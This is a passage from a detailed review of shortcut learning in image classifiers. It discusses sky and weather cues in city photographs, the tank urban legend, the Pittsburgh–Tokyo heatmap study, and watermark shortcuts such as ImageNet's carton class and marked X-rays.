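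Networks may rely on a simple cue even when more accurate complex cues are available. In another of their tests, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and the complex cues were always right. Networks of six different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, although they could have reached 100% by using the complex cues. They got 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples right, more than the 95% possible with the simple cue alone, which suggests that they had memorised most of the examples where that cue was wrong.

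Images of digits stacked on cars are very different from ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used such partly artificial data because they had no general definition of a feature. The results also depend on the simple cue being available in every picture. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that when simple cues identified only some subgroups, networks used the cues for those subgroups and still learned complex features for the rest. If a quarter of the pictures of city A carry an archive's logo, a network might use the logo to classify those pictures and the buildings to classify the others.

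A third line of work concerns frequency. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites work by Rahaman and colleagues, who found that networks first learn low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. Frequency has a different meaning for images, where low frequencies are broad, smooth areas and high frequencies are fine detail such as brick joints. A bias towards smooth functions does not by itself make a network prefer smooth areas such as the sky, so that preference has to be tested with experiments on images. Hermann and colleagues provide some evidence that image frequency matters. When they altered the spatial frequencies of the background, networks changed how much they relied on it.

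### How easily a network can extract a cue

Hermann and colleagues separate two properties that the earlier experiments had often mixed. *Predictivity* is how often a cue indicates the correct label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. The strengths *a* and *b* in the two-weight model are a simple form of availability. They generated examples with two noisy cues and compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data. When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the more available cue even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased towards the available cue.

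Linear models showed little of this bias in the experiments, which limits what the two-weight model can explain. When the cues sometimes disagree, a linear model can make up for a faint façade signal with a larger weight, as it did after 10,000 steps in the example above. It continues to favor the sky indefinitely only if the sky always matches the label. Adding one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a clear bias.

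Hermann and colleagues used several approximations to derive a formula for the trade-off in very wide networks with one such layer. According to the formula, the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of availability and a measure of predictivity. For example, a cue that is right 85% of the time would outweigh one that is right 90% of the time once it is about 1.24 times as strong.

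The researchers then tested the idea with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours both indicated the label. A convolutional network, ResNet-18, relied more on the shape that covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network relied more on the circle even if its colour was the less reliable guide. In Waterbirds pictures, the same kind of network relied on the background more than the statistics justified. Its accuracy on birds with a conflicting background improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or took away the background's colour. This suggests that a large cue such as the sky has an advantage over a small one such as a doorway, but the experiments used birds, faces and simple shapes rather than buildings.

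### Sixteen white pixels

A shortcut does not have to be large, however. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, planted a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in every training picture. Its position depended on the class, so it always gave away the answer. They did this with four collections of small pictures (handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers and everyday objects) and compared three kinds of network:

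- A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and responds to local patterns.
- A multilayer perceptron connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.
- A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others.

They tested each network on pictures with and without the square. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the square and much lower without it, and a larger gap meant the network relied more on the square. The gap was largest for vision transformers, smaller for multilayer perceptrons and smallest for convolutional networks. A high learning rate, meaning large training steps, widened the gap for all three. Both this paper and its successor show the gaps only in charts, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

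The successor, by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), has the same title and adds a second kind of shortcut, a change of brightness in part of the picture. It also compares transformers with and without positional encodings, the added numbers that indicate where each patch belongs in the picture. The paper is inconsistent about this comparison. According to its abstract, transformers without the encodings are the ones that almost entirely ignore the real content, but according to its results and conclusion, transformers with the encodings rely most on the shortcuts, and those without them come close to convolutional networks. The results are more plausible for a square whose position reveals the class, since the encodings supply information about position.

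The ranking also has limited relevance to city photographs because it is based on a position cue. A convolutional filter responds the same way wherever a pattern occurs, so position is harder for a convolutional network to use. Cloud, haze and colour casts do not depend on position in this way, so the three networks could rank differently on them.

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) describes training two transformers on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, with each class tinted a different colour, and testing them on untinted pictures. The transformer that selects which patches to process appeared to depend less on the tint than DeiT, a standard vision transformer, especially when the selective model was allowed more processing. Two transformers can therefore rely on the same shortcut to different degrees, and ranking models by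 broad type hides such differences.

### Whether networks abandon a shortcut

In the example with exceptions, the façade overtook the sky only after long training. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose a general theory of when such a switch happens. It rests on weight decay, a common training option that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. They assume that a network can fit the training data in two ways, with a shortcut that needs large weights or with real features that need smaller ones. The network finds the shortcut first, and weight decay then slowly pulls it towards the solution with smaller weights. The time this takes is proportional to

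(1 / *ηλ*) · ln(*V*_shortcut / *V*_real)

where *η* is the learning rate, *λ* the strength of the weight decay and each *V* the sum of the squared weights in that solution, known as the squared norm. Because of the logarithm, a norm ratio of 9 takes only twice as long as a ratio of 3. Halving the weight decay also doubles the time. The theory predicts that weak decay leaves the shortcut in place, moderate decay brings a late switch and strong decay prevents the network from learning properly.

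In one experiment, researchers put a coloured border four pixels wide on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of objects. Each class was assigned a colour, which appeared on a chosen share of its training pictures. The rest of the class's pictures got a random wrong colour. After a small convolutional network had trained for 200 passes through the data, its accuracy on pictures without a border depended heavily on how often the border colour had matched the class in training.

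| Border colour right in training | Accuracy without a border |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

Chance is 10%, so the network trained with a perfect cue had learned nothing usable about the objects. When only 5% of the training photographs were exceptions, accuracy reached nearly 60%. This is the study's clearest result, and it agrees with the two-weight model, in which only the exceptions show that the sky is unreliable.

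The evidence for weight decay as the mechanism is much weaker. When the border was right 95% of the time, the small network was most accurate under the weakest decay (58% to 69%), followed by moderate decay (55% to 58%) and strong decay (26% to 44%), although one of the paper's captions places the peak in the moderate range. The predicted relation between weight decay and delay did not appear either. ResNet-18 fits the theory better. With batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, its accuracy was 73.9% under weak decay, 78.1% under moderate and 74.7% under strong. But with group normalisation, a related method, accuracy at moderate decay fell to 50.5% even though the weight norm shrank by almost the same proportion, so a shrinking norm is not a reliable sign that a network has given up a shortcut.

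The theory also depends on which solution has the larger weights. Truong and Truong assign the larger norm to the shortcut in their formal definition, but the smaller one when they explain why networks find the shortcut first. Either can be true in the two-weight model. If the sky is always right, a score of 3 requires a squared weight of 9 using the sky alone and 900 using the façade alone, so weight decay favours the sky. If 100 of 1,000 photographs are exceptions, a model that follows the sky must also memorise those 100. With private details of strength 1.4, this raises its squared norm to about 1,800, and the façade solution has the smaller norm. With private details of strength 4.5, the squared norm of the sky solution is only about 190, so the shortcut again has the smaller norm. Weight decay can therefore work for or against a shortcut, depending on how hard the exceptions are to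 memorise.

Exceptions also help to explain a disagreement about longer training. Suhail and Sethi found that networks relied more on the white square the longer they trained, whereas Truong and Truong expect networks to abandon shortcuts late in training. But the white square always predicted the correct label, and when Truong and Truong used a border that always did so, their network didn't abandon the shortcut either. Longer training and weight decay also failed to change the network in *Gradient Starvation*, which had been trained on data that its preferred feature separated completely.

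The theory does not hold for more natural pictures. On Waterbirds, Truong and Truong tried six strengths of weight decay, and accuracy in the worst group stayed between 7.2% and 9.3%. On a collection of celebrity faces, where the network had to detect smiles and the spurious cue was blond hair, accuracy in the worst group was slightly higher under the weakest decay (89.1%) than under the strongest (87.0%). Their explanation for both results is that the norm does not clearly separate shortcut features from real ones in these collections, for example because a network encodes a background at every level from colour to whole scenes. City photographs would probably pose the same problem, since sky, light and vegetation also appear at every level. Bayat and colleagues' ordinary network reached 72.6% in the worst Waterbirds group, so the choice of network and training procedure can matter far more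 than the strength of the weight decay.

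## Sky, clouds and light

A street photograph often contains more sky than doors, windows or cornices, and most of that sky is nearly the same colour. If the sky fills a third of a photograph, and an overcast sky is 50 levels brighter than a deep blue one on the usual scale from 0 to 255, cloud raises the average brightness of the whole picture by about 17 levels. If window frames cover 2% of the picture, replacing them with frames that are 50 levels brighter raises the average by one level.

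Shrinking a picture also preserves the sky better than fine architectural detail. When a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is reduced to 32 by 32, each new pixel is the average of a 7 by 7 block. Pixels within a block of sky have about the same colour, so averaging preserves it. A glazing bar two pixels wide fills only two-sevenths of its block and loses more than 70% of its contrast.

Some networks compute an average of this kind. ResNet-18, the convolutional network from the circle-and-square experiment, reduces a photograph to a 7 by 7 grid and averages each feature over the grid before it calculates the scores. A feature that responds to cloud may be active at 16 of the 49 positions, and one that responds to a doorway at only one or two.

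The colour of the sky depends on the weather, the hour and the camera's processing, so it indicates much about the light in the rest of the scene. *Seeing through Satellite Images at Street Views* (2025) describes a system that uses this connection when generating street views from satellite pictures. The system counts how often each colour occurs among the sky pixels of a real street view and uses the counts to describe the lighting. With counts from a different photograph, it can render the same street in different light.

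*ZenSVI* (2024), an open-source package for street-view research, includes classifiers that detect weather (clear, cloudy, foggy, rainy or snowy), lighting conditions and glare in street photographs. Even crude measurements contain much of this information. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, Tan (2026) calculated six statistics, including average brightness, contrast and colour saturation, for 4,000 hand-labelled street photographs. Cloud, snow, rain and glare each had a distinct profile. In fog, average saturation was 38% of its value in clear weather.

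### The tank detector that learned the weather

The best-known example of a network that learned to recognize the weather instead of its intended subject is a story about tanks. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published in 2008, researchers for the US Army train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network classifies 100 held-back photographs without a mistake (a same-source test) but does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own pictures (a new-source test). The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. Yudkowsky added that he had never found an original source for the story.

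The writer Gwern Branwen went looking for one. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, he collects versions from 1992 onwards, and they disagree on almost every detail. In the 1992 version, by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the tanks stand in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, the reverse of Yudkowsky's account. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, blamed differences in how two rolls of film were developed. In Blay Whitby's beginner's guide to AI, a photographer takes pictures of the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, so the network learns the angle of the shadows. In other versions the tanks are Soviet or made of plywood, and one person remembers hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

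Some authors cite no source for the story, and the citations others give go back no further than someone like Hubert Dreyfus. The 1992 article calls the story a "legend", but Dreyfus left out that word when he retold it in a book the same year. Branwen concludes that the story is an urban legend.

He traces it to a remark by Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where a speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. His email does not mention anyone testing this.

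Branwen believes that the talk was about the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who in 1964 published a system for recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Neither their paper nor Kanal's recollections from 1991 mention a failure. According to Kanal, the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Branwen also doubts that the system could have relied on average brightness, because the researchers first applied a Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and so cancels out any brightness added equally to all pixels. Shadows would remain, since they have edges, but the photographs seem to have been taken in similar light and from too low an altitude to show clouds.

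A legend is by far the most likely explanation, given the contradictions and the missing sources. The link to Kanal and Randall is weaker. Fredkin remembered two pictures of the same field and a "random net" that learned by training, but Kanal and Randall used aerial photographs and set their weights by statistical estimates, without step-by-step training. Fredkin may therefore have heard a different talk. The lack of any reported failure is also weaker evidence than usual, because the Army kept the final reports secret.

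A more recent story has changed in a similar way. People often describe a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, as if this had surprised its developers. Branwen points out that Ribeiro and colleagues, who built the network in 2016, trained it badly on purpose to test whether people would notice. He thinks that dataset bias is real but the tank story exaggerates it, and that writers should use documented cases instead.

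### Pittsburgh or Tokyo

*Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization* (2019), by Shi, Khademi and van Gemert of Delft University of Technology, documents a case with city photographs. The researchers trained four convolutional networks to tell Pittsburgh from Tokyo. The Tokyo pictures came from the Tokyo 24/7 dataset, whose main database has 76,000 images, with views in 12 directions from each spot. The Pittsburgh dataset has 250,000 images, with 24 views per spot, in 12 directions and at two angles. The researchers used 76,000 of these so that both cities had the same number. They split the pictures 6:2:2 into training, validation and test sets, which leaves about 15,200 test pictures per city.

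Two of the networks were standard designs, VGG11 and ResNet-18. The other two, called Simple and Simpler, were shallow networks with four and three convolutional layers. The error counts in the table are calculated from the accuracies. The last column, calculated from the layer sizes, gives the part of the 224 by 224 picture that can affect a single unit in the last convolutional layer.

| Network | Test accuracy | Errors in about 30,400 pictures | Area that can affect one unit |
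|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 99.98% | 6 | 134 × 134 pixels |
| ResNet-18 | 99.96% | 12 | essentially the whole picture |
| Simple | 99.31% | 210 | 88 × 88 pixels |
| Simpler | 98.18% | 553 | 60 × 60 pixels |

To find out which parts of the pictures mattered, the researchers made a heatmap for every test picture with a standard method, Grad-CAM, and kept the regions above a threshold. A second network, trained to label every pixel as one of 150 kinds of object, identified what those regions contained. For each object *p* and city *c*, they then calculated the ratio

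*R*(*p*, *c*) = Σᵢ *M*(*p*, *i*) / Σᵢ *N*(*p*, *i*)

where the sums run over all pictures *i* of the city. *N* is the number of pixels that show the object in picture *i*, and *M* is the number of those that lie in the highlighted region. If the Pittsburgh pictures contained 100 million sky pixels and 40 million of them fell in highlighted regions, *R* for sky in Pittsburgh would be 0.4.

*Interpretable Deep Visual Place Recognition* (Shi, 2018), the master's thesis behind the paper, lists buildings and sky among the main objects in VGG11's highlighted regions for both Pittsburgh and Tokyo. Skyscrapers and ground stood out only in Pittsburgh, and signboards and fences only in Tokyo. A network that told the cities apart by whether the sky was clear or cloudy would highlight the sky in both. But the network could also be using the shape of rooflines, which is part of the architecture. VGG11's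 heatmap has only 14 by 14 cells, each 16 pixels wide, so a cell labelled as sky can include the edge of a roof.

The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on how much of each picture a network highlights. A network that highlighted a random half of every picture would give every object an *R* of about 0.5, and one that highlighted a random tenth would give about 0.1. In Tokyo, *R* was higher for VGG11 and ResNet-18 than for the shallow networks on every object. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper networks learn more meaningful features, but larger highlighted regions would also raise *R*, and they note that ResNet-18 focuses on wider regions. It is therefore safer to compare objects within one network than to compare networks.

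### Why the shallow networks may have used the sky

The paper's most direct statement about the sky, made beside some example heatmaps, is that a shallow network "triggers on the sky" or on disjoint regions of the picture. *Sight-Seeing in the Eyes of Deep Neural Networks* (Khademi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) had already reported this in a pilot with three networks, all more than 99% accurate. It describes a clear or cloudy sky as an "unwanted bias" that the shallow network picked up more than the deeper ones did. VGG11 most often highlighted pathways in Pittsburgh and Japanese signs in Tokyo.

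The layer sizes may explain this. In Simpler, a unit in the last convolutional layer responds to a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, about 7% of the picture. A patch of that size can contain plenty of sky but rarely a complete façade. The fully connected layers that follow have to build any larger structure by combining these patches. VGG11 has eight convolutional layers, and units in the last one respond to much larger patches, so it has more opportunity to learn features such as a whole signboard. This fits the theory that networks favour cues that are easy to extract, although Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks were more biased towards such cues. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because Hermann and colleagues used generated data with two controlled cues, while Khademi and colleagues compared networks of different designs on real streets.

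However, there is little evidence for the remark. It is based on a few example pictures, and the published values of *R* for sky appear only in a chart. Nobody replaced the skies to see whether the network's answers changed. A heatmap can show that the sky was important, but not whether the network used its colour, clouds or outline.

A more robust result is that the four networks relied on different regions of the pictures. The researchers measured the average difference between two networks' heatmaps for the same picture, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The difference was 0.31 to 0.45 for networks of different designs, compared with 0.23 to 0.27 for two training runs of the same design. All four networks still almost always identified the right collection, so the two collections must differ in several ways, any of which was enough to tell them apart.

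### One dataset for each city

Each city came from its own dataset, so any difference between the datasets, such as the number of angles, could also serve as a cue. If one of Pittsburgh's two angles points further upwards, about half of the Pittsburgh pictures contain more sky than a Tokyo picture of a similar street, and the amount of sky alone would help to identify the city. The cameras, seasons and file compression may differ as well. Shi used only daytime pictures of Tokyo, which rules out darkness as a cue but not the weather or the time of day.

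The split raises a second problem, because Shi and colleagues do not say whether they kept all views of one spot in the same set. If they assigned pictures at random, each Tokyo test picture had 11 others from its spot, each with a 60% chance of being in the training set. The probability that none of them was is 0.4¹¹, or about 4 in 100,000, so on average fewer than one of the 15,204 Tokyo test pictures would have no training picture from the same spot. In Pittsburgh, with 23 other views per spot, this would practically never happen.

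Two views taken from the same spot at the same time have the same sky, light and season, even if they show different buildings. Neighbouring views also overlap if the twelve directions are evenly spaced and each picture covers more than 30 degrees. A network could then do well on the test set partly by recognising places and days from the training set. Putting all the views from each spot in either the training set or the test set would solve that problem, but it would not remove the differences between the two datasets.

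The accuracies cannot show whether any of the networks learned architecture, though this is an inference from the experiment's design and not a finding of the researchers. The networks may have learned it. Shi observes that the highlighted Pittsburgh buildings were typically tall and made of steel and glass, while those in Tokyo were low and made of wood and brick. But a network that used only sky and camera traces might have scored just as well, and the experiment included no pictures from a third source to distinguish the two possibilities.

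### The same street on another day

Recent studies of weather and season are mostly about models that describe or rate streets. Unlike the Delft experiment, they can show how much these conditions change a model's output when the buildings stay the same.

Tan used Google Street View pictures of 435 places in five US cities where annotators had found no substantial redevelopment between 2007 and 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, rated each picture from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, such as safety, wealth and greenery. Ratings of the same place differed by an average of 0.80 points between consecutive visits, about two-thirds of the 1.19-point average difference between two places in the same city. At one Oakland site where nothing had been built or removed, the ratings shifted by 1.08 points between a first visit and a second, when the trees were bare and the sky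 was overcast.

Weather accounts for little of the differences between visits. Asking the twelve questions in a different order changed the ratings by 0.53 points, and saving the picture with slightly different JPEG compression changed them by 0.52. Tan estimates that half of the variance between visits comes from such instability in the scoring. He then tried to predict the differences from the six image statistics, the time between the visits and the season. For ten of the twelve qualities, the prediction was worse than assuming the average difference every time. The best prediction, for greenery, explained 7.5% of the variance.

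These statistics had easily distinguished fog and cloud from clear weather, so a weather cue can be plain in the picture and still have little measurable effect on a model's answers. Tan did not train the model on these streets, so the ratings had no built-in connection with the weather. That is an important difference from the collection of a thousand photographs, where the model reached 90% accuracy by following the sky. The six statistics describe each picture only as a whole, so they could miss an effect of clouds in one part of it.

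Tan did find an effect of weather when he added artificial fog, rain and other disturbances to 150 clear daytime photographs from 109 cities. With fog at about its natural strength, another vision-language model rated streets as more boring, by 0.38 standard deviations of the ratings, and more depressing, by 0.24. These shifts are smaller than the random variation in the rating of a single picture. But averaging over many pictures reduces only the random variation, so if all the photographs of one city were taken on foggy days, the full effect would remain in a comparison of city averages.

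Zhuang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the same principle on a larger scale, generating sunny, cloudy and rainy versions of 88,000 street views to study how weather affects people's impressions. The buildings stay the same across versions, provided that the generator changes only the weather.

Tan reports that Ki and colleagues (2026) compared repeated Street View pictures using models trained on human ratings, and found that the weather on the day shifted the scores by different amounts in different cities. According to *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (2026), they could reduce the distortion by keeping only clear-weather pictures, but this meant covering fewer places. In the collection of a thousand photographs, that filter would leave 50 of the 500 pictures of city A.

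### Leaves on the trees

Season has a stronger effect than weather in these studies, at least on measures of vegetation. According to the University of Pennsylvania, a 2025 study by its researchers Xiaojiang Li and Shengao Yi, with others, used more than 262,000 street views from 40 cities to measure how far season distorts the Green View Index, an estimate of the greenery visible in a street. The average error was 54%, and the distortion was greatest in places with distinct seasons.

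Tan found that in Boston and Seattle, the greenery score of an unchanged street differed by 1.51 points between a picture with leaves and one without, compared with 0.87 points between two pictures both with leaves or both without. For most other qualities, matching the seasons made little difference.

Season matters especially for a city classifier because Street View cars photograph many streets in one campaign. In Tan's data, for 63% of the pairs of consecutive visits to a place, another place in the same city was photographed in the same two months. Changes in greenery scores at such places had a correlation of 0.26, or 0.31 when the trees had leaves in only one of the two campaigns. Street views from a single campaign therefore show the same season, and if each city has only one campaign, a classifier can use the season to identify the city.

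Harada and Oki (2025) note in *How Do Weather and Time of Day Affect Street Impression?* that large street-view datasets usually contain only pictures from clear days. This limits the use of cloud as a cue within such a dataset, but not the use of leaves or the height of the sun. Cloud can also become a stronger cue when a developer adds pictures from elsewhere. If the pictures of city A come from a clear-weather survey and those of city B are residents' snapshots in all weathers, every picture with a cloudy sky will be from city B.

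For some tasks, light and climate are legitimate evidence. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) identifies 16 types of clue that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave when locating street photographs, including sky, climate, and lighting and shadow. A low midday sun helps narrow down the latitude if the date is known.

### How much the legend exaggerates

Branwen gives several reasons why a modern network is less likely to repeat the mistake in the tank story. Developers often standardise the pixel values and randomly brighten, darken or recolour the training pictures, which makes overall brightness a poor guide. The random changes help, but they don't remove the clouds from a cloudy sky. Standardising helps only if the program treats each picture separately. If it subtracts the same average from every picture, as is common, the brighter pictures remain brighter.

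He also argues that convolutional networks favour edges and shapes over averages, and that developers usually start with a network already trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has a thousand classes and pictures from many sources, so no single shortcut works for all of them. This is a good argument for large, varied collections, but it applies less to a collection with two cities and one source for each, where a single shortcut can be enough. The Delft researchers did see a small convolutional network respond to the sky, and Branwen himself mentions a 2019 study in which a convolutional network may have recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them.

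Branwen's point that heatmaps would reveal the problem has better support. The Delft researchers noticed the sky because they made heatmaps, and the accuracies of 98% and more would not have made them suspicious. Branwen also cites a demonstration in which covering the sky in a picture of a tank hardly affected a standard network, while covering the tank's treads did. But the demonstration used only one picture, and it is weak evidence about a network trained on a collection in which the sky predicts the label.

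The most serious exaggeration in the tank story may be its ending, in which the network's accuracy falls to chance. Branwen points out that when Torralba and Efros moved classifiers between collections, accuracy dropped noticeably but never close to zero. In the coloured-border experiment, accuracy fell to chance only when the border had matched the class in every training picture. The tank story likewise depends on every tank appearing under one kind of sky and every empty forest under the other.

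Large collections from many photographers rarely have such a perfect match, but small ones can. Branwen documents a project by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a heatmap showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. A team that photographs one city on Monday and another on Tuesday runs the same risk, because the sky may differ between the two days.

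## Watermarks, street signs and scripts

Photographers and websites add watermarks and captions to photographs, and some cameras print the date in a corner. These marks usually have the same position and size whatever the picture shows, so they may indicate where a file came from but nothing about the building. Shop signs and street names are part of the scene, and a name carved above a doorway is even part of the architecture. A shop sign may hang for years and appear in every photograph of the shop. The script on signs can be a cue by itself, because it stays the same when the words change. For example, a bakery and a bank in Tokyo probably both write their names in Japanese characters.

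### Strokes without words

Recognising the script on a sign is much easier for a network than reading the sign, which requires identifying the characters and their order. A line of writing is a row of short, closely packed strokes of similar width, and their typical directions and spacing differ between scripts. Latin capitals have many vertical strokes with clear gaps between them. Arabic letters join along a baseline, and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, a bar runs along the top of each word. Chinese characters fill equal squares, and some have a dozen strokes or more. Japanese mixes such characters with simpler syllable signs.

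A convolutional filter that responds to short edges in one direction will respond many times along the writing on a sign. If the network then averages each feature over the picture, as ResNet-18 does, the result is close to a count of strokes of each type. This count may be enough to tell Japanese signs from French ones, even though it doesn't identify any words.

The pattern can also remain when the words are too small to read. Reducing a photograph from 3,000 to 224 pixels in width shrinks characters 80 pixels high to about 6 pixels. A character with four stacked horizontal strokes needs at least seven pixels, four for the strokes and three for the gaps, so nobody could read it at that size, but the sign would still have a finer texture than the wall around it. Experiments would be needed to show whether a network could still recognise the script, and most experiments on writing as a cue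 have used larger characters, in watermarks.

### The carton watermark

ImageNet has a class called "carton", for cardboard boxes. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) report in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many of the training pictures in this class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, while none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. The watermarks give the names of carton factories or people to contact there. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, recognised 48% of the cartons in the validation set, compared with 76% of all the pictures in that set.

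Heatmaps for the training pictures highlighted the watermark, but they were hard to interpret because the watermark lies on top of the box. The researchers therefore wrote the Chinese word for "shortcut", 捷径, three times in half-transparent white across the middle of every picture in the validation set. This counterfactual test set is called ImageNet-W.

*Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021), which proposes adding marks to pictures so that networks trained on them learn nothing useful, gives the formula for blending in such a mark. Where a stroke covers a pixel, the new value is

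new value = *α* · mark + (1 − *α*) · original value

In ImageNet-W, *α* is about 0.5 and the mark is white (255). A dark pixel with the value 50 becomes about 153, and a light one with the value 240 becomes about 248. Pixels between the strokes do not change.

The watermark reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, a drop of 26.7 points and the largest among 32 models of different designs, sizes and training collections. The network had correctly classified pictures of a hen, an ostrich and a tiger shark, but it labelled them as cartons when the watermark was added. The researchers' slides give an average drop of 10.7 points for the 32 models, but in the paper this figure appears under a table of only 19 of them. The supplement lists all 32, and their drops average 9.1 points.

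The carton shortcut explains only part of this drop. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose from 0.07% to 7.6%, much less than the 26.7 points of accuracy it lost. The model probably put many pictures in other wrong classes because the writing covered part of the object. The shortcut seems to explain even less of the drop for CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. One version lost 4.4 points of accuracy, but its average probability for "carton" rose by only 0.01 points.

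The carton pictures provide better evidence. Li and colleagues found that writing on the pictures made cartons easier to recognise, whereas writing that merely got in the way would make them harder to recognise. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, to 88%, and all 32 models improved, by between 6 and 52 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the 12-point gain of several CLIP models amounts to six pictures. On another test set, with ten cartons, two of these CLIP models did not improve. The shortcut is therefore well established for networks trained on ImageNet and less certain for CLIP. The researchers also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, which could explain the effect in those models.

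The largest gain, 52 points, came from a network trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of artworks, a method meant to make networks rely on shape instead of texture. Repainting changes the surface of a cardboard box but preserves the outlines of the characters, and sometimes makes them stand out more. Training against one shortcut can therefore strengthen another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this effect puzzling and notes that there is no theory of when it occurs.

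### Chinese characters or just more ink?

The watermark in ImageNet-W reads "shortcut" rather than the name of a carton factory, so the networks' response to it did not depend on the original words. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* tested ResNet-50 with other texts to find out what the response did depend on, and reports the tests in its supplement.

| Watermark | Change in overall accuracy | Change in accuracy on cartons |
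|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| Latin letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |

Li and colleagues suspect that the other texts had less effect because their shapes are simpler. The two Chinese texts support this, since both have six characters but the first has 57 strokes and the second only 19. The Japanese word, written in simple syllable signs, disturbed the network least overall but still helped it with cartons more than the English word did. This suggests that the network also responds to some feature of East Asian writing other than the amount of ink. However, each row covers only one text and 50 cartons, and the difference between Japanese and English is five pictures.

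In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested scripts more systematically. They added a string of seven random symbols, in a fixed font size and at a random position, to each of 998 ImageNet pictures. The symbols were Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters, or digits. For each of the thousand class outputs of 20 ImageNet networks, they then calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the watermark gets a higher output than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the output does not distinguish the two groups, and an AUC of 1 means it is always higher for pictures with the watermark.

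The best class outputs detected Chinese watermarks much more reliably than any other kind of watermark. The watermarks were random strings with no meaning, so the networks must have been responding to the look of the characters. Latin letters, Hindi and digits mostly raised the outputs for things that normally have writing on them, such as "web site" and "book jacket", while Chinese characters raised those for "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, one of the older networks, up to 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to Chinese watermarks.

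This matters for city photographs because many developers start from a network already trained on ImageNet, which has features that respond to Chinese characters. Many of these characters also appear on Japanese signs, so the cue might be easy to extract from the start when training a classifier for Tokyo. Bykov and colleagues found that leaving out the most sensitive 0.5% of features before training the last layer on new pictures greatly reduced the network's dependence on the watermarks. Leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

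Images in a class may carry other text besides a watermark. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that the carton pictures often also have a domain name or a time stamp in the bottom right corner. Cropping out the corners would leave the characters in the middle.

### A copyright tag and marks on X-rays

In another well-known case, Lapuschkin and colleagues described in 2019 an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. Researchers often call this kind of shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

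Hospital marks on X-rays, such as the metal token mentioned earlier, have a similar effect. Palepu and Beam (2022) studied this effect in a controlled experiment in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*. They assigned a symbol to each of five heart and lung conditions and added symbols to 90% of their training X-rays. In 90% of those X-rays, the symbols were for the conditions the patient had, and in the rest they were for the conditions the patient did not have.

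A convolutional network trained on these pictures had an average AUC of 0.87 on unmarked X-rays, the same as one trained without symbols. When the symbol appeared on every X-ray with the condition and on no others, the AUC rose to 1.000. When it appeared only on X-rays without the condition, the AUC fell to 0.001, so the network ranked almost every healthy patient above every sick one. The network had learned to recognise the conditions but relied on the symbol whenever one was present, which tests on unmarked X-rays alone would not have revealed.

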